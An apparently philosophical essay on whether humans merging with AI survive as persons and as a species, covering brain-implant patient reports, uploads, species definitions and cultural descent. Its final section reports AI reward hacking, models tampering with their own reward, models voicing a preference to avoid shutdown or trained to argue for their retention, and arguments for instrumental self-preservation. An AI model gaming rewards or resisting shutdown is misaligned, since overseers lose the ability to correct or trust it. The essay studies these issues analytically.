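An AI assistant easily has the first two features, and many users would give it the third. It often lacks the fourth, because it produces answers that its user has never considered. In *Surviving Cognitive Hybridization*, Facal thinks this matters for personal identity. He thinks it doesn't matter whether neurons or an AI store a person's memories, as long as they remain available. But if beliefs and intentions start in the AI and the person adopts them without reflection, her psychological connectedness may weaken. He proposes that a stable structure of beliefs, reasons and intentions, endorsed by a single agent, has to persist.

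Clark and Chalmers count automatic trust as a reason to regard the device as part of the mind, while Facal regards unreflective acceptance as a threat to the person. Both could be right, since an assistant whose suggestions a woman never questions may be tightly joined to her mind and still make her later beliefs less her own. But Facal's requirement of reflection is demanding, because people pick up many ordinary beliefs from parents and newspapers without it.

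Becoming one subject requires more than either account describes. Otto's notebook has no point of view, so Otto does not share his with it. A human and an AI would be a single subject only if one point of view included what both of them perceived, wanted and felt. If the AI could keep a secret from the human or bargain with her, they would still be two subjects.

| Sign | Using a tool | Extending a mind | Becoming one subject |
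|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts an action | The person | The person, often relying on what the device supplies | The joint mind, with no separate author in either part |
| Who can veto it | The person, who can ignore the device | The person in principle, though she rarely checks | The joint mind, which can only change its own decision |
| What removal takes away | An ability | Memories or beliefs that she treated as her own | Part of the subject who would otherwise notice the loss |

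Casey Harrell's speech implant is a useful test of these signs. He starts each sentence by trying to speak, and software works out the most likely words. According to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), about a year after the surgery the researchers began feeding his recent sentences to a language model, which uses them to choose what fits the context. Harrell can reject a sentence altogether, but he can't always correct it to match what he meant. When he tries to fix one by replacing, inserting or deleting words, he estimates that he gets it entirely right only 30 to 40% of the time.

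By these signs the implant is a tool, and Harrell talks about it as one. In Harrell and Card, *Living life through a brain-computer interface* (2026), he calls his daily routine with it a little boring, which he says is what one wants in a product. He also "cannot fathom" his life without it, so a person can depend completely on a device and still regard it as equipment.

It is not always clear whether the person or the computer acted. In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* (2025), all seven users of a headset that reads brain signals through the scalp reported only low or partial control, and some credited the computer with part of what happened. Slides by the ethicist Frederic Gilbert quote an implant user who wondered after a mistake, "Did I think that?" Such doubt is evidence that the interface is confusing, but not that the user and the computer are one subject, since two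 people rowing a boat may also be unsure which of them turned it.

### What people with implants report

The best-known reports come from an Australian trial of a device that warned people with epilepsy about their seizures. Electrodes on the brain's surface recorded its activity, software learned each patient's patterns, and a handheld unit signaled the risk. Surgeons implanted the device in 15 people. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of them for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), five in person for about an hour each and one by email.

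Four of the six felt more confident or more in control. One of these, a woman, said the device "became me". Another woman said its constant warnings made her feel she had no control, and she became depressed. A patient who mostly ignored the signals said the technology was not an integral part of them. Gilbert and colleagues caution that the results can't be generalized.

The patients' reactions varied widely, though the device never stimulated the brain or started an action. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the same device could be part of one patient's mind and not another's, because the patients trusted it and relied on it to different degrees. The number of patients whose sense of self changed is also open to dispute. Gilbert and colleagues put it at two out of six, but *Narrative Devices* argues that their analysis takes a somewhat restricted view of how information from an implant can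 affect identity.

*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews over six years with one patient from such a trial. She felt more able to act with the implant, and suffered lasting distress after surgeons removed it. She is Rita Leggett, who had had severe epilepsy since she was three and had to give up the implant against her will, according to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. In an interview for *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, she said, "We became one." She may well be the woman who said in the 2017 interviews that the device became her, in which case the most striking statements in this literature come from one person.

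*Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (Cassinadri and Ienca, 2024) compares theories on which a mind can extend into a device with theories on which it cannot. If Leggett's mind extended into her implant, the surgeons removed part of her mind. If it didn't, they removed a tool that her confidence and habits had come to depend on. Her distress would be expected in either case, so it can't show which theory is correct.

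Losing a device can also mean losing other things. One user on Gilbert's slides compares removal to the trauma of a spinal cord injury, a terrible loss but one the injured person survives. *Recognizing Brain Pioneering as Hard Work* (Versalovic, Mamede and colleagues, 2026) quotes a former trial participant who missed the job and the companionship even more than the device. For some people with Parkinson's disease, removing a deep brain stimulator can cause a medical emergency. Interviewers who ask only whether a patient feels a loss will not learn which kind it is.

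Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, argue that patients who agreed before surgery to have an implant removed later may need to be asked again once it has become part of how they act. They write that the "I" who consents is not identical, in relevant respects, to the "I" who must later give up the device. Their recommendation is sensible even if the patient is numerically the same person, because she now knows what living with the implant is like.

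The evidence on how often implants change people is thin. Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, reviewed 100 publications on removing implants and found only seven in which identity was integral to the discussion. Another review, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025), covers 77 texts: 65 opinion pieces or literature reviews, 10 interview studies and two original articles with quantitative data.

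Deep brain stimulation is a better place to look for personality changes because it alters brain activity instead of only recording it. For *I Miss Being Me*, Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease about how the stimulation had affected them, and the title suggests that some may miss who they were before. The participants in *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* (2021) were untroubled. One cheerfully called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person.

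In a small questionnaire study, *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (2025), 12 of 17 patients with brain stimulators said they had become less extraverted, and relatives of 14 of the 17 reported an increase in neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distressed. The disease, the drugs or faulty memory could explain much of this result. The study also included 15 patients who had no brain implant and instead received a Parkinson's drug through a pump. Ten of them reported becoming less conscientious, almost the same proportion as the 11 of 17 with stimulators. Patients and relatives also had to remember what the patient had been like before treatment, often several years earlier.

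Surgeons' reviews are more reassuring. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* (2025) describes changes in personality or identity as unusual, and typically mild and temporary. According to *Shaping the Future of Psychiatric Neurosurgery* (2025), transformative changes are rare, and patients often say they feel like themselves again.

The two sides are partly counting different things. A man can become less outgoing and still feel like himself, and a woman who feels like herself again after surgery may have changed a great deal since the week before it. A fair conclusion is that moderate personality changes are common among people receiving these treatments and reports of a wholly new self are rare, but nobody knows how many of the moderate changes the implant causes. None of these findings shows that a person has ceased to exist, since the patient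 who misses her old self remembers being that self.

### The brain's shrinking share

No current patient resembles the woman in case D after several decades. Suppose that her brain and the AI start out doing equal amounts of processing, and that the AI's amount doubles every year while the brain's stays the same. After *n* years, the brain's share of the total is

1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

If the AI part of a merged mind starts with the same processing capacity as the brain and doubles every year, the brain's share of the total falls from 50% to 33% after one year, 11% after three, 3% after five and about 0.8% after seven. After twenty years it is roughly one part in a million. Nobody knows how to compare a brain's processing with a computer's with any precision, but an error there makes little difference. If the AI started with only a tenth of the brain's capacity, the brain's share would drop below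 1% about 3.3 years later than if the two started equal.

It is much less clear that the share of processing is the right measure. The brain does as much processing in year seven as it did at the start. If a woman hires 128 people who each work as hard as she does, she does less than 1% of the work but may still run the company.

Even within the brain, the amount of processing is a poor guide to what makes someone a person. About 80% of human neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Some people born with almost no cerebellum live fairly independently, whereas a small injury to the brainstem can leave someone permanently unconscious.

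A better measure would be how much of what the pair does depends on her. One could ask how many decisions would have been different if her values had been, and whether she can still stop the AI when she disagrees with it. By this measure, a brain that did 0.8% of the processing could matter more than one that did 50% but only kept her breathing and upright.

But her control could become nominal long before anyone took it away. If the AI makes a thousand decisions for each one she has time to examine, and also supplies the facts she uses to examine it, her veto will rarely change anything. She would also face pressure to give it up. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander points out that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing.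 He expects the same to happen with combinations of humans and AI, so he thinks people will not merge with AI by default.

Chess is a special case because its rules determine what counts as winning. No rules do that for a life, and the woman in case D could keep contributing the most important thing, a view about what the pair should be trying to do. But Alexander's example does show that a partner who only slows things down will be under pressure to leave, and by year seven she may be slowing down almost everything except the choice of goals.

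### What dies with the brain

Suppose a woman merges with an AI at 30 and her brain dies at 80, when the AI handles nearly all of the pair's memories and plans. If the pair has 1,000 psychological links from one day to the next and 990 of them run through the AI, the successor keeps 99% of the links on the day the brain dies. An upgrade that destroys a tenth of the links would be a larger break. On a psychological criterion of identity that allows any reliable cause for these links, a single mind could therefore easily survive the death of its human brain.

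The successor's links to the woman of 30 could be much weaker. The AI may have recorded her experiences from the inside since they joined, but they joined after her childhood. If she only told it about her childhood, it knows the stories but doesn't have the memories, like the climber who learned from his companion what the shout was. Anything she never recalled while they were joined would be lost with the brain. She could reduce the loss by deliberately recalling her early memories while the AI recorded them, if such recording is possible.

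All this assumes that the woman and the AI had become one subject. If they were still two, a person died when her brain died, and the AI is more like a widower who knows her stories and plans to finish her garden. Outsiders might find it hard to tell whether the two had become one, because in either case the AI would carry on with her plans and could speak in her voice.

Consciousness could matter more than any of these links. If the AI feels nothing, all of the pair's experience takes place in the brain, even when the brain does only 0.8% of the processing, and it stops when the brain dies. Unlike the artificial cells in case B, the AI replaces no brain tissue, so the woman would stay conscious until her brain died. But her staying conscious until then would not assure her that anyone would be conscious afterwards.

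### Verdicts on cases A and D

| Test | A: implant and assistant | D: while the brain lives | D: after the brain dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human organism (animalism) | Survives | Survives | Person ends when the body dies |
| Psychological criterion, normal cause | Survives | Survives while the brain still carries enough links | Person ends |
| Psychological criterion, any reliable cause, if the AI was never a person | Survives | Survives | Survives if the two had become one mind |
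| Psychological criterion, any reliable cause, if the AI was already a person | Survives | Person ends if the two become one mind | Person has already ended, or ends with the brain |
| Non-reductive view | Survives, presumably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Relation R, with any cause (Parfit) | What matters is kept | Kept, to a lesser degree as her own links weaken | Kept only as far as the AI carries her links |

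Case A is easy because the implant changes very little. Even if the woman came to rely on the assistant as Otto relies on his notebook, removing it would be like losing some of her memory, which people survive.

In case D, the tests agree far more while the brain is alive than after it dies, but the dangerous part may come before then. She could learn a lot about whether the AI has become part of her mind by having it switched off for a week every year. If she carries on with her life, only somewhat irritated, the AI is still a tool. If she has lost beliefs and plans that she thought were hers, her mind may already extend into the AI. The test will eventually become unsafe, because a brain that has handed most of its work to the AI may not manage alone for a week, and by then it will be too late for her to take that work back. If she and the AI never became one subject, the AI that remains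 after her death will be no more her than the AI in case E is, however much it remembers about her.

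## Testing for descent: species, lineage and culture

Suppose the woman in case D survives the death of her brain and goes on thinking in the machine. The tests of personal survival can't show whether she is still a member of *Homo sapiens*, since a person might continue to exist after she stops belonging to her species, just as a species continues after individual members die.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*, biologists offer more than twenty definitions of the word "species". Most of them depend on which organisms can breed with each other, what the organisms are like, or where they came from. These tests all give the same answer for a cow, but they may give different answers for an upload.

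### Breeding

The best-known definition of a species goes back to the zoologist Ernst Mayr in 1942. According to the summary in *Different species problems and their resolution* (de Queiroz, 2005), members of a species interbreed naturally and have viable, fertile offspring. Horses and donkeys can mate, but they count as two species because their mules are almost always sterile. A person with an implant or artificial brain cells can still have children with anyone she could have had them with before, but an upload or an AI can't interbreed with humans.

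The interbreeding test works for populations but not for individuals. A girl of six and a woman of seventy cannot have children, and nobody doubts that they are human. A defender of uploads could fairly ask why infertility should exclude an upload if it doesn't exclude the woman of seventy. The natural answer is that she had human parents, but this relies on her descent rather than on whom she can breed with.

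Mayr's definition also works poorly for organisms that reproduce without mating, such as bacteria, many insects and some reptiles. Taken strictly, it implies that they don't form species at all, although asexual reproduction is the most common kind on Earth. Uploads that reproduced by copying themselves would be in the same position. The breeding test would exclude them from our species without classifying them as anything else.

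### Shared traits

Evolution makes it very unlikely that a species has an essence, a trait that all its members have and nothing else does, although people once thought every species had one. A mutation can remove any trait from some future member, and unrelated species can acquire the same trait separately, as pandas and primates did with opposable thumbs.

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed a looser version, in which a species has a cluster of traits that tend to occur together, but no single trait is required. Mechanisms such as interbreeding, shared ways of developing and exposure to the same selection pressures keep the traits together. If we know that Lizzy is a dog, we can reasonably expect her to have four legs, but she would still be a dog if she had three.

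Biologists who classify species by similarity look mainly at bodies, genes and development, so uploads would fit poorly even though they would share a great deal with the people they came from. An upload has no chromosomes and never grew from an embryo. Its likeness to a human being comes from a scanner rather than from any of Boyd's mechanisms. A supporter of uploading could list only mental traits, such as language and a sense of humor, but this would include uploads and exclude newborn babies.

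A cleverer argument from similarity compares uploading to metamorphosis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Boyd that species contain lasting differences as well as similarities, and one of its examples is the caterpillar and the butterfly. By analogy, humans and their uploads might be two stages of one species. But butterflies lay eggs that hatch into caterpillars, whereas the uploads in case C leave nothing that grows into a human being. The comparison would be much better if they kept frozen embryos and raised human children who later uploaded too, but then *Homo sapiens* would not have ended.

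### Place in a line of descent

In 1974 the biologist Michael Ghiselin argued that a species is not a kind of thing, like copper, but one particular thing with a history. Hull (1978), in *A Matter of Individuality*, defended the same view. Copper can turn up anywhere in the universe, and a lump on a distant planet is copper whatever its origin. Hull held that a species cannot be like this if it is to evolve:

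1. Selection makes a rare trait common in a species only if parents pass the trait to their offspring.
2. Parents can pass on a trait only if there is a causal connection between one generation and the next.
3. So a species that evolves by selection must be a connected series of generations, located in a particular stretch of space and time.

An organism then belongs to its species by being attached to it, as a twig is to a tree. Xu and Lei (2025), in *Species individualism*, report that most biologists and philosophers now accept that species are individuals in this sense, though they consider the word "individual" a metaphor. Critics take the word more literally. According to the blog essay *what is an individual*, biologists usually use it to mean something whose parts work together, as the members of a football team do, and species don't seem to be like that. This is a fair objection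 to the word, but the descent test requires only that the generations be connected.

De Queiroz tries to reconcile the rival definitions by arguing that they all treat species as "separately evolving" lineages of connected populations, where a lineage is a population extended through time. Breeding barriers, distinctive traits and separate ecological niches are properties that a lineage may or may not acquire, and are useful as evidence that two lineages have separated. One objection is that he offers no independent way to tell when one lineage has become several. This matters for people who alter their children, though hardly for uploads.

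On the descent view, an organism belongs to a species by ancestry, however closely it resembles other organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an organism outside the lineage to a son's best friend who looks just like the son but isn't in the family. The comparison is imperfect because families, unlike species, can adopt members from outside. An adopted child is human because her birth parents were.

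An upload, even a perfect one, fails this test and so is not *Homo sapiens*. It does come from a human being, and bacteria reproduce by copying themselves. But the scanner copies the state of one brain, including what its owner learned and remembered, and not the material from which human organisms make new ones. Even if copying counted as reproduction, uploads would exchange no genes with humans and would change independently of them. By de Queiroz's definition they would therefore be a separate lineage, or no species at all, since he takes populations to consist of organisms.

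Parfit's replica on Mars is a harder case, because he is made of flesh and has human DNA. He could have children with a human colonist, and he is human by the tests of breeding and shared traits. But nobody conceived him, so a strict descent test excludes him and leaves his children with only one human parent, which is hard to believe. A defender of the test could point out that it requires only an "appropriate" causal connection with the rest of the species, and that copying a whole human body, genome included, might be one. That seems sensible, but it makes the test depend heavily on what counts as "appropriate", and it doesn't help the upload, which has no genome.

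Suppose human parents edited hundreds of their daughter's genes, and surgeons gave her artificial brain cells soon after birth. She may be less like her grandparents than an upload would be, but unlike the upload, she belongs to the human lineage. People born without the capacity to reason or to live with others are still human.

Even a partial breeding barrier would not necessarily exclude her from the species. In a ring species, populations form a ring in which neighbors can interbreed but distant ones cannot. They still count as one species because the populations in between connect them. The altered child could likewise remain human if she could have children with only some people, provided those people had children with everybody else. If altered people had children only with one another for hundreds of generations, they would become a separate branch. Sauchelli's property H would still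 cover that branch, and nobody could name the generation in which it left *Homo sapiens*.

### Turning into another species, and splitting

A species can end without its lineage dying out. *Closing the gap between palaeontological and neontological speciation and extinction rate estimates* distinguishes four patterns of change, and each has a possible human counterpart.

| Pattern | What becomes of the old species | How it could happen to humans |
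|---|---|---|
| Change along a single line | It counts as extinct, but its descendants are alive | Everyone's inherited traits change over many generations |
| Budding | It lives on beside the new species | One group stops having children with the rest, who stay as they are |
| Splitting in two | It ends, and two new species descend from it | Two groups stop having children with each other, and both change greatly |
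| Extinction without descendants | It ends, and so does its line | The last human beings die childless |

When a species changes along a single line, biologists call each named stage a chronospecies and the disappearance of the earlier stage pseudoextinction. The boundary between stages is partly a matter of naming. No mother in such a line gives birth to a child of a different species, but fossils from far enough apart in time differ too much to share a species name.

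Selection favors whatever leaves more surviving offspring, and this can mean losing a capacity, as fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes. Finneron-Burns is therefore too optimistic when she suggests that evolution would probably give a species of *Homo* descended from ours higher capacities. Her own paper mentions Bostrom's scenario in which people evolve to be numerous and unintelligent.

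To help tell the patterns apart, paleontologists check whether two forms lived at the same time. *A new, transitional centrosaurine ceratopsid from the Upper Cretaceous Two Medicine Formation* applies this check to a series of horned dinosaurs in which each form seems to lead to the next. If two of the forms overlapped in time, the earlier one could not simply have turned into the later one, so the line must have divided. Polar bears, for instance, descend from brown bears, which are still plentiful.

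By this check, merging would not be pseudoextinction. People would convert one at a time, partway through their lives, alongside people who had not converted, so the old and new forms would overlap from the start. If the converts could reproduce in their own way, the nearest biological pattern would be budding. If everyone converted and nobody had children, humans would go extinct without biological descendants. The fact that species often turn into other species therefore gives no reassurance about uploading, because those transitions happen through slow genetic change.

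Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, suggest that machines that outlived humans might restart life from chemicals and steer evolution towards beings like us. Paleontologists call a similar case an Elvis taxon, a group that resembles an extinct one but evolved separately, after the singer's many impersonators. On the descent view, the new beings would not be *Homo sapiens*, however closely they resembled us. If the machines thawed human embryos instead, the children would be *Homo sapiens*, because they would continue the human lineage after a pause.

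### What an implant user's children inherit

People have pierced their ears for thousands of years, and babies are still born with unpierced ears. Children wouldn't inherit brain implants either. If both parents in case A have one, their daughter is born with an ordinary human brain, and so is the daughter of two patients who have finished the 100 months of case B. Either daughter would need her own operation to have what her parents have.

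This follows from the first step of Hull's argument, because a trait that parents don't pass on cannot build up from one generation to the next. Every adult on Earth could have an implant for a thousand years without founding a new species. If the implant factories then closed permanently, the next generation would be much like the people alive now. The species would recover in about a lifetime, even though Case B may be irreversible for the patient.

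The habit of implanting people could be passed down, as languages and religions are, and a lasting habit can eventually affect which genes are common. Where people kept cattle and drank milk for thousands of years, the ability to digest milk in adulthood became common. If people relied on implants for most of their remembering for that long, natural memory might weaken, since a poor memory would no longer be much of a handicap. But that would be a change within the human lineage, the kind that leads to a chronospecies. Parents who edit their embryos' genes could produce one much sooner.

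Merging would start a new lineage only if the successors made more of their own kind. A billion people could survive as uploads, but if they never produced another upload, there would be no next generation. Uploads could create one by copying themselves, letting the copies diverge, and then copying those. This lineage would be unusual by biological standards, because each copy would begin life knowing everything its parent had learned, without having to be taught it as human children are.

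### A species that dwindles without a death toll

Suppose that 5% of each generation choose to become uploads and have no biological children, while the other 95% have just enough children to keep up their own numbers. To keep killing out of the example, suppose also that the 5% live out their natural lives and are scanned only at the end. The share of the original population that remains after *n* generations is

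0.95ⁿ

After 14 generations, or about 350 years, 49% of the original number would be left. A starting population of eight billion people would have fallen to about 3.9 billion, roughly as many as in the early 1970s. If none of the uploads had been switched off, there would be 4.1 billion of them, so people and uploads together would still total eight billion. After 90 generations, only 1% of the original number of people would be left. It would take about 445 generations, or some 11,000 years, for the expected number of people to fall below one.

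The population declines because the uploaders have no children, not because they upload. Nobody is killed, and the figures would be the same if 5% of each generation joined a celibate religious order. If the uploaders first had children at the same rate as everyone else, the population would stay at eight billion.

The decline would also be easy to stop. If the women who didn't convert had about 2.1 children each instead of two (ignoring children who die young), they would make up the loss. It might even stop by itself. If a tenth of families never converted and always raised their children to do the same, while 5% of everyone else converted in each generation, the population would fall towards 800 million and level off. Groups that have no children tend to shrink relative to groups that do, as the celibate Shakers did once they stopped attracting converts.

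But suppose nothing stops it. On Mayr's test, the species ends when no breeding population is left, and biologists would call it functionally extinct some time before the last person died. On the descent view, the lineage ends without biological descendants, so this is true extinction rather than pseudoextinction. The species is also extinct on the shared-trait test, unless the list contains only mental traits. At generation 14, with almost four billion people alive, the species would not be extinct on any of these tests. Someone who accepts the looser psychological criterion would say that every convert had survived, both then and at the end, and this would not contradict any of the biologists.

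### Mind children

Moravec's "mind children", the machines that people would build and teach, would be humanity's cultural descendants. He argued that people already receive much of what they need through culture rather than genes, and he expected that machines would eventually pass culture from one generation to the next, with no need for human bodies.

Cultural descent is real. French descends from Latin, although many French speakers have no Roman ancestors. French resembles Latin because each generation learned to speak from an earlier one, and that chain distinguishes descent from coincidence. An AI trained on human writing is connected to us in the same way. Creatures on another planet who happened to write *Hamlet* would not be Shakespeare's heirs, but an AI that can recite the play can do so because he wrote it. An AI can therefore belong to a human cultural lineage, but this does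 not make it part of the human biological lineage, just as learning French does not give a person Roman ancestors.

An AI trained on text also receives only part of human culture. Most people who have ever lived wrote nothing down, and they taught their children a great deal by example, such as how to calm a baby or carry water. The training text contains, at best, descriptions of these skills.

Lavazza and Vilaça apply the idea of an heir to a case of human extinction. They imagine a slow disaster, perhaps a ruined climate, that leaves time to build humanoid robots, each of which would study a particular person and acquire that person's voice, knowledge, tastes and affections. They also suggest that an AI that wiped us out would be a "super-successor", since humans had created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and went on to have both good and bad descendants.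 The comparison shows that a descendant need not be good. But Cain belonged to Adam's family by birth, so his story can't show that creating and educating something is enough to make it a descendant.

An heir to human culture uses what it received for its own purposes, finds fault with some of it and hands on the result. A grandson is an heir to his grandmother's cooking if he makes her dishes, changes them when he can't get the ingredients, decides that she used too much salt and teaches his own version to somebody else. A cookbook that preserves her recipes in an archive is only a record, because it stays as it is until someone uses it. The same is true of a library, so being a product of human culture isn't enough to make something an heir.

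By this standard, perfect imitation is the wrong goal. Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot, Klara, to become her sick daughter Josie if the girl dies. A robot that stayed exactly like Josie would be a superb record of her, but Josie would have changed as she grew up. Klara behaves more like an heir when she comes to believe, without being taught, that the Sun has special powers and will help people who please it, a mistake that people have often made too.

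Their plan for choosing the robots' characters also conflicts with their claim that the whole of the human heritage would remain in each robot, if that heritage includes our vices. They want an algorithm to select traits for the new society, with antisocial tendencies left out or inhibited. An heir may reject part of an inheritance, as children of quarrelsome parents sometimes do, but a robot can't reject a trait that its makers removed in advance.

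The AI in case E is a cultural heir if, after people have gone, it continues our mathematics, challenges what it has read and trains later systems on the results. If it sits idle, it is only a record, even if it could still answer questions. Much the same is true of uploads, since a stored scan that nobody runs is only a record of someone.

### Verdicts on the five cases

| Case | Can breed with humans | Has typical human traits | In the human lineage | If everyone did it | Cultural heir |
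|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: implant and assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Species continues | Yes |
| B: part-by-part replacement | Yes | Yes, except for the brain cells | Yes | Species continues | Yes |
| C: scan and copy | No | Mental traits only | No | Species ends if nobody has children | Yes, if the copies run and pass on what they know |
| D: while the body lives | Yes | Yes, though the AI adds others | Yes | Species continues for now | Yes |
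| D: after the body dies | No | Some mental traits | No | Species ends if nobody has children | Yes, if the AI carries on what it learned |
| E: AI built from scratch | No | Some mental traits | No | Species has ended for another reason | Yes, if it does more than store what it learned |

The uploads in case C do no better than the AI in case E on any of the biological tests, and cultural descent distinguishes them only by degree. An upload of a midwife, for example, would know how to deliver a baby in a way that no text could teach. The biological concept of a species can still be used to decide whether the species has ended, even if, as Bostrom would argue, it doesn't track what we have reason to value.

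The verdicts on C and D also depend on the assumption that nobody has children. If people everywhere raised families first and were scanned in old age, and their children did the same, *Homo sapiens* would continue indefinitely by every test, alongside a growing number of scanned ancestors.

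## How evolved survival drives differ from designed goals

People have a survival drive, an evolved disposition to stay alive that works through hunger, pain, fear and attachment. Machines have designed goals, which a maker wrote into them or trained them to have. A designed goal can also lead a machine to protect itself, but for different reasons. Ancestry is a poor guide to what a successor wants, because a successor with no human ancestors might resist being switched off, and human parents might have a daughter whose edited genes left her indifferent to dying.

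### How a body keeps its owner alive

Natural selection favors survival only as a means to reproduction. A cautious animal that lives long but never breeds doesn't pass on its caution. Animals don't have to know this for selection to work. As the philosopher Maarten Boudry explains in an essay for Human Progress, evolution has given them more immediate goals, such as food, safety, sex and status, which tended to lead to offspring in their ancestors' environments. The central goal is homeostasis, which means keeping the body's internal state within tolerable limits.

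When a woman sweats on a hot day, her blood becomes saltier. Cells in her brain detect the change and signal her kidneys to retain water, without her noticing. If that isn't enough, she gets thirsty. Thirst is unpleasant and gets worse until she drinks, and then it stops. The feeling gets her to act when her body can't fix the problem automatically, and hunger and cold work in much the same way. These drives don't depend on understanding death, since a newborn baby cries from hunger without knowing that babies can starve.

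Feeling pain does much to protect people from injury. People born unable to feel it can understand that injuries are dangerous, but they still bite their tongues, burn their hands and walk on broken bones, and many die young.

The feelings that help keep us alive respond to signs of danger, which are not always reliable. Carbon dioxide building up in the blood is the main trigger for the urge to breathe, and a lack of oxygen triggers it only weakly. For our ancestors, the two nearly always occurred together. But a pilot whose cabin slowly loses pressure still breathes out carbon dioxide, so he may feel fine, even cheerful, until he passes out.

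### Several drives, some of them fatal

The survival drive is a collection of mechanisms that can fail separately. A woman known in the medical literature as S.M. lost both amygdalae, brain regions that help detect threats, to a rare disease. She shows almost no fear of snakes or of people who threaten her. Yet she panicked when she inhaled air rich in carbon dioxide in an experiment.

Some of the mechanisms even work against the individual. In many octopus species, the mother stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies at about the time they hatch. Two small glands make her stop eating. When a researcher removed these glands from brooding females, they abandoned their eggs, began to eat again and lived much longer.

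The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when selection favors helping a relative at one's own expense:

rB > C

A gene for helping relatives tends to spread when rB is greater than C, where C is the number of offspring the helper loses, B is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is one half for a child or a full sibling and one eighth for a first cousin. Suppose a gene leads its bearer to die saving three full siblings, each of whom will have as many children as she would have had. If we count that number of children as 1, then C is 1 and rB is 3 × ½ = 1.5, so the gene tends to spread. If she saves only one sibling, rB is 0.5, and the gene tends to disappear. This process, called kin selection, explains the honeybee's suicidal sting, since a worker bee rarely has young of her own and defends a hive full of relatives.

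Hamilton's rule describes which dispositions spread, not how individuals make decisions. A father who runs into a burning house to save his child acts out of attachment, and he would do the same for an adopted child. A machine that put its own survival above everything else would therefore be more single-minded than the creatures evolution produced.

### How a goal gets into a machine

The older way to give a machine a goal is to specify it. The programmer of a chess engine writes down what counts as checkmate and how to score a position, and the engine searches for moves with high scores. This leaves little doubt about what the goal is, but the programmer may have written down the wrong one. A cleaning robot that scores a point for every gram of dust it picks up could raise its score by emptying its bag onto the floor and picking up the same dust again.

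Language models acquire their aims mainly through training. In the first stage, pretraining, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model is good at predicting the next word in a vast amount of human writing. That writing includes many accounts of people who are afraid to die, and the model learns to predict what they say. In later stages, developers train the model on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or other programs score them, and the training program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely.

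An AI's aim results from training, and no developer writes it down. Training rewards behavior, and different aims can produce the same behavior. Researchers trained one AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same rewards during training, and the AI had learned to go right.

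Language models can also learn more than their trainers meant to teach. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which models learned to exploit loopholes in a series of tasks. In under 1% of later trials, they tampered with their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. This was presumably unintended too, though the paper warns that such answers don't show that a model has a motive.

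Developers can also deliberately train a model to preserve itself, which makes survival a designed goal. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. One model, acting as a university's help-desk assistant, argued so strongly for its own retention that a judge gave it 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although it did not refuse instructions or deceive anyone.

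### The robot that has to cross the road

People disagree about whether machines will want to survive if nobody designs them to. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that they will not. They say that intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal and does not supply one. We associate intelligence with ambition because it helped our ancestors gain status and have children, but orangutans are intelligent and mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun argue that AI never went through natural selection, so it never needed a survival instinct and can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

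Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence alone does not create a wish to live. Making a pocket calculator a billion times faster would not make it fear being switched off. But they assume that people will succeed in giving machines the goals they intend, which is doubtful when those goals are set through training. They also assume that a machine has no reason to protect itself unless somebody directly gives it one.

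The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2014) argued against the second assumption, saying that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay in operation. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with a robot that has to cross a street to fetch coffee. Even without any fear of trucks, an AI steering the robot won't drive it in front of one, because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee. This is instrumental self-preservation, which means protecting oneself only to achieve some other goal. The same reasoning favors acquiring money and energy, which are useful for nearly every purpose.

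The robot's reason to protect itself has limits that a survival drive doesn't have. It has a reason to keep running only if that makes the coffee more likely to arrive than switching it off would. When nobody else can fetch coffee, the reason is strong. But if a better robot is waiting to take over, the first robot's goal gives it a reason to be switched off. A mother might be comforted to hear that somebody kind and capable would raise her children if she died, but she would still not want to die.

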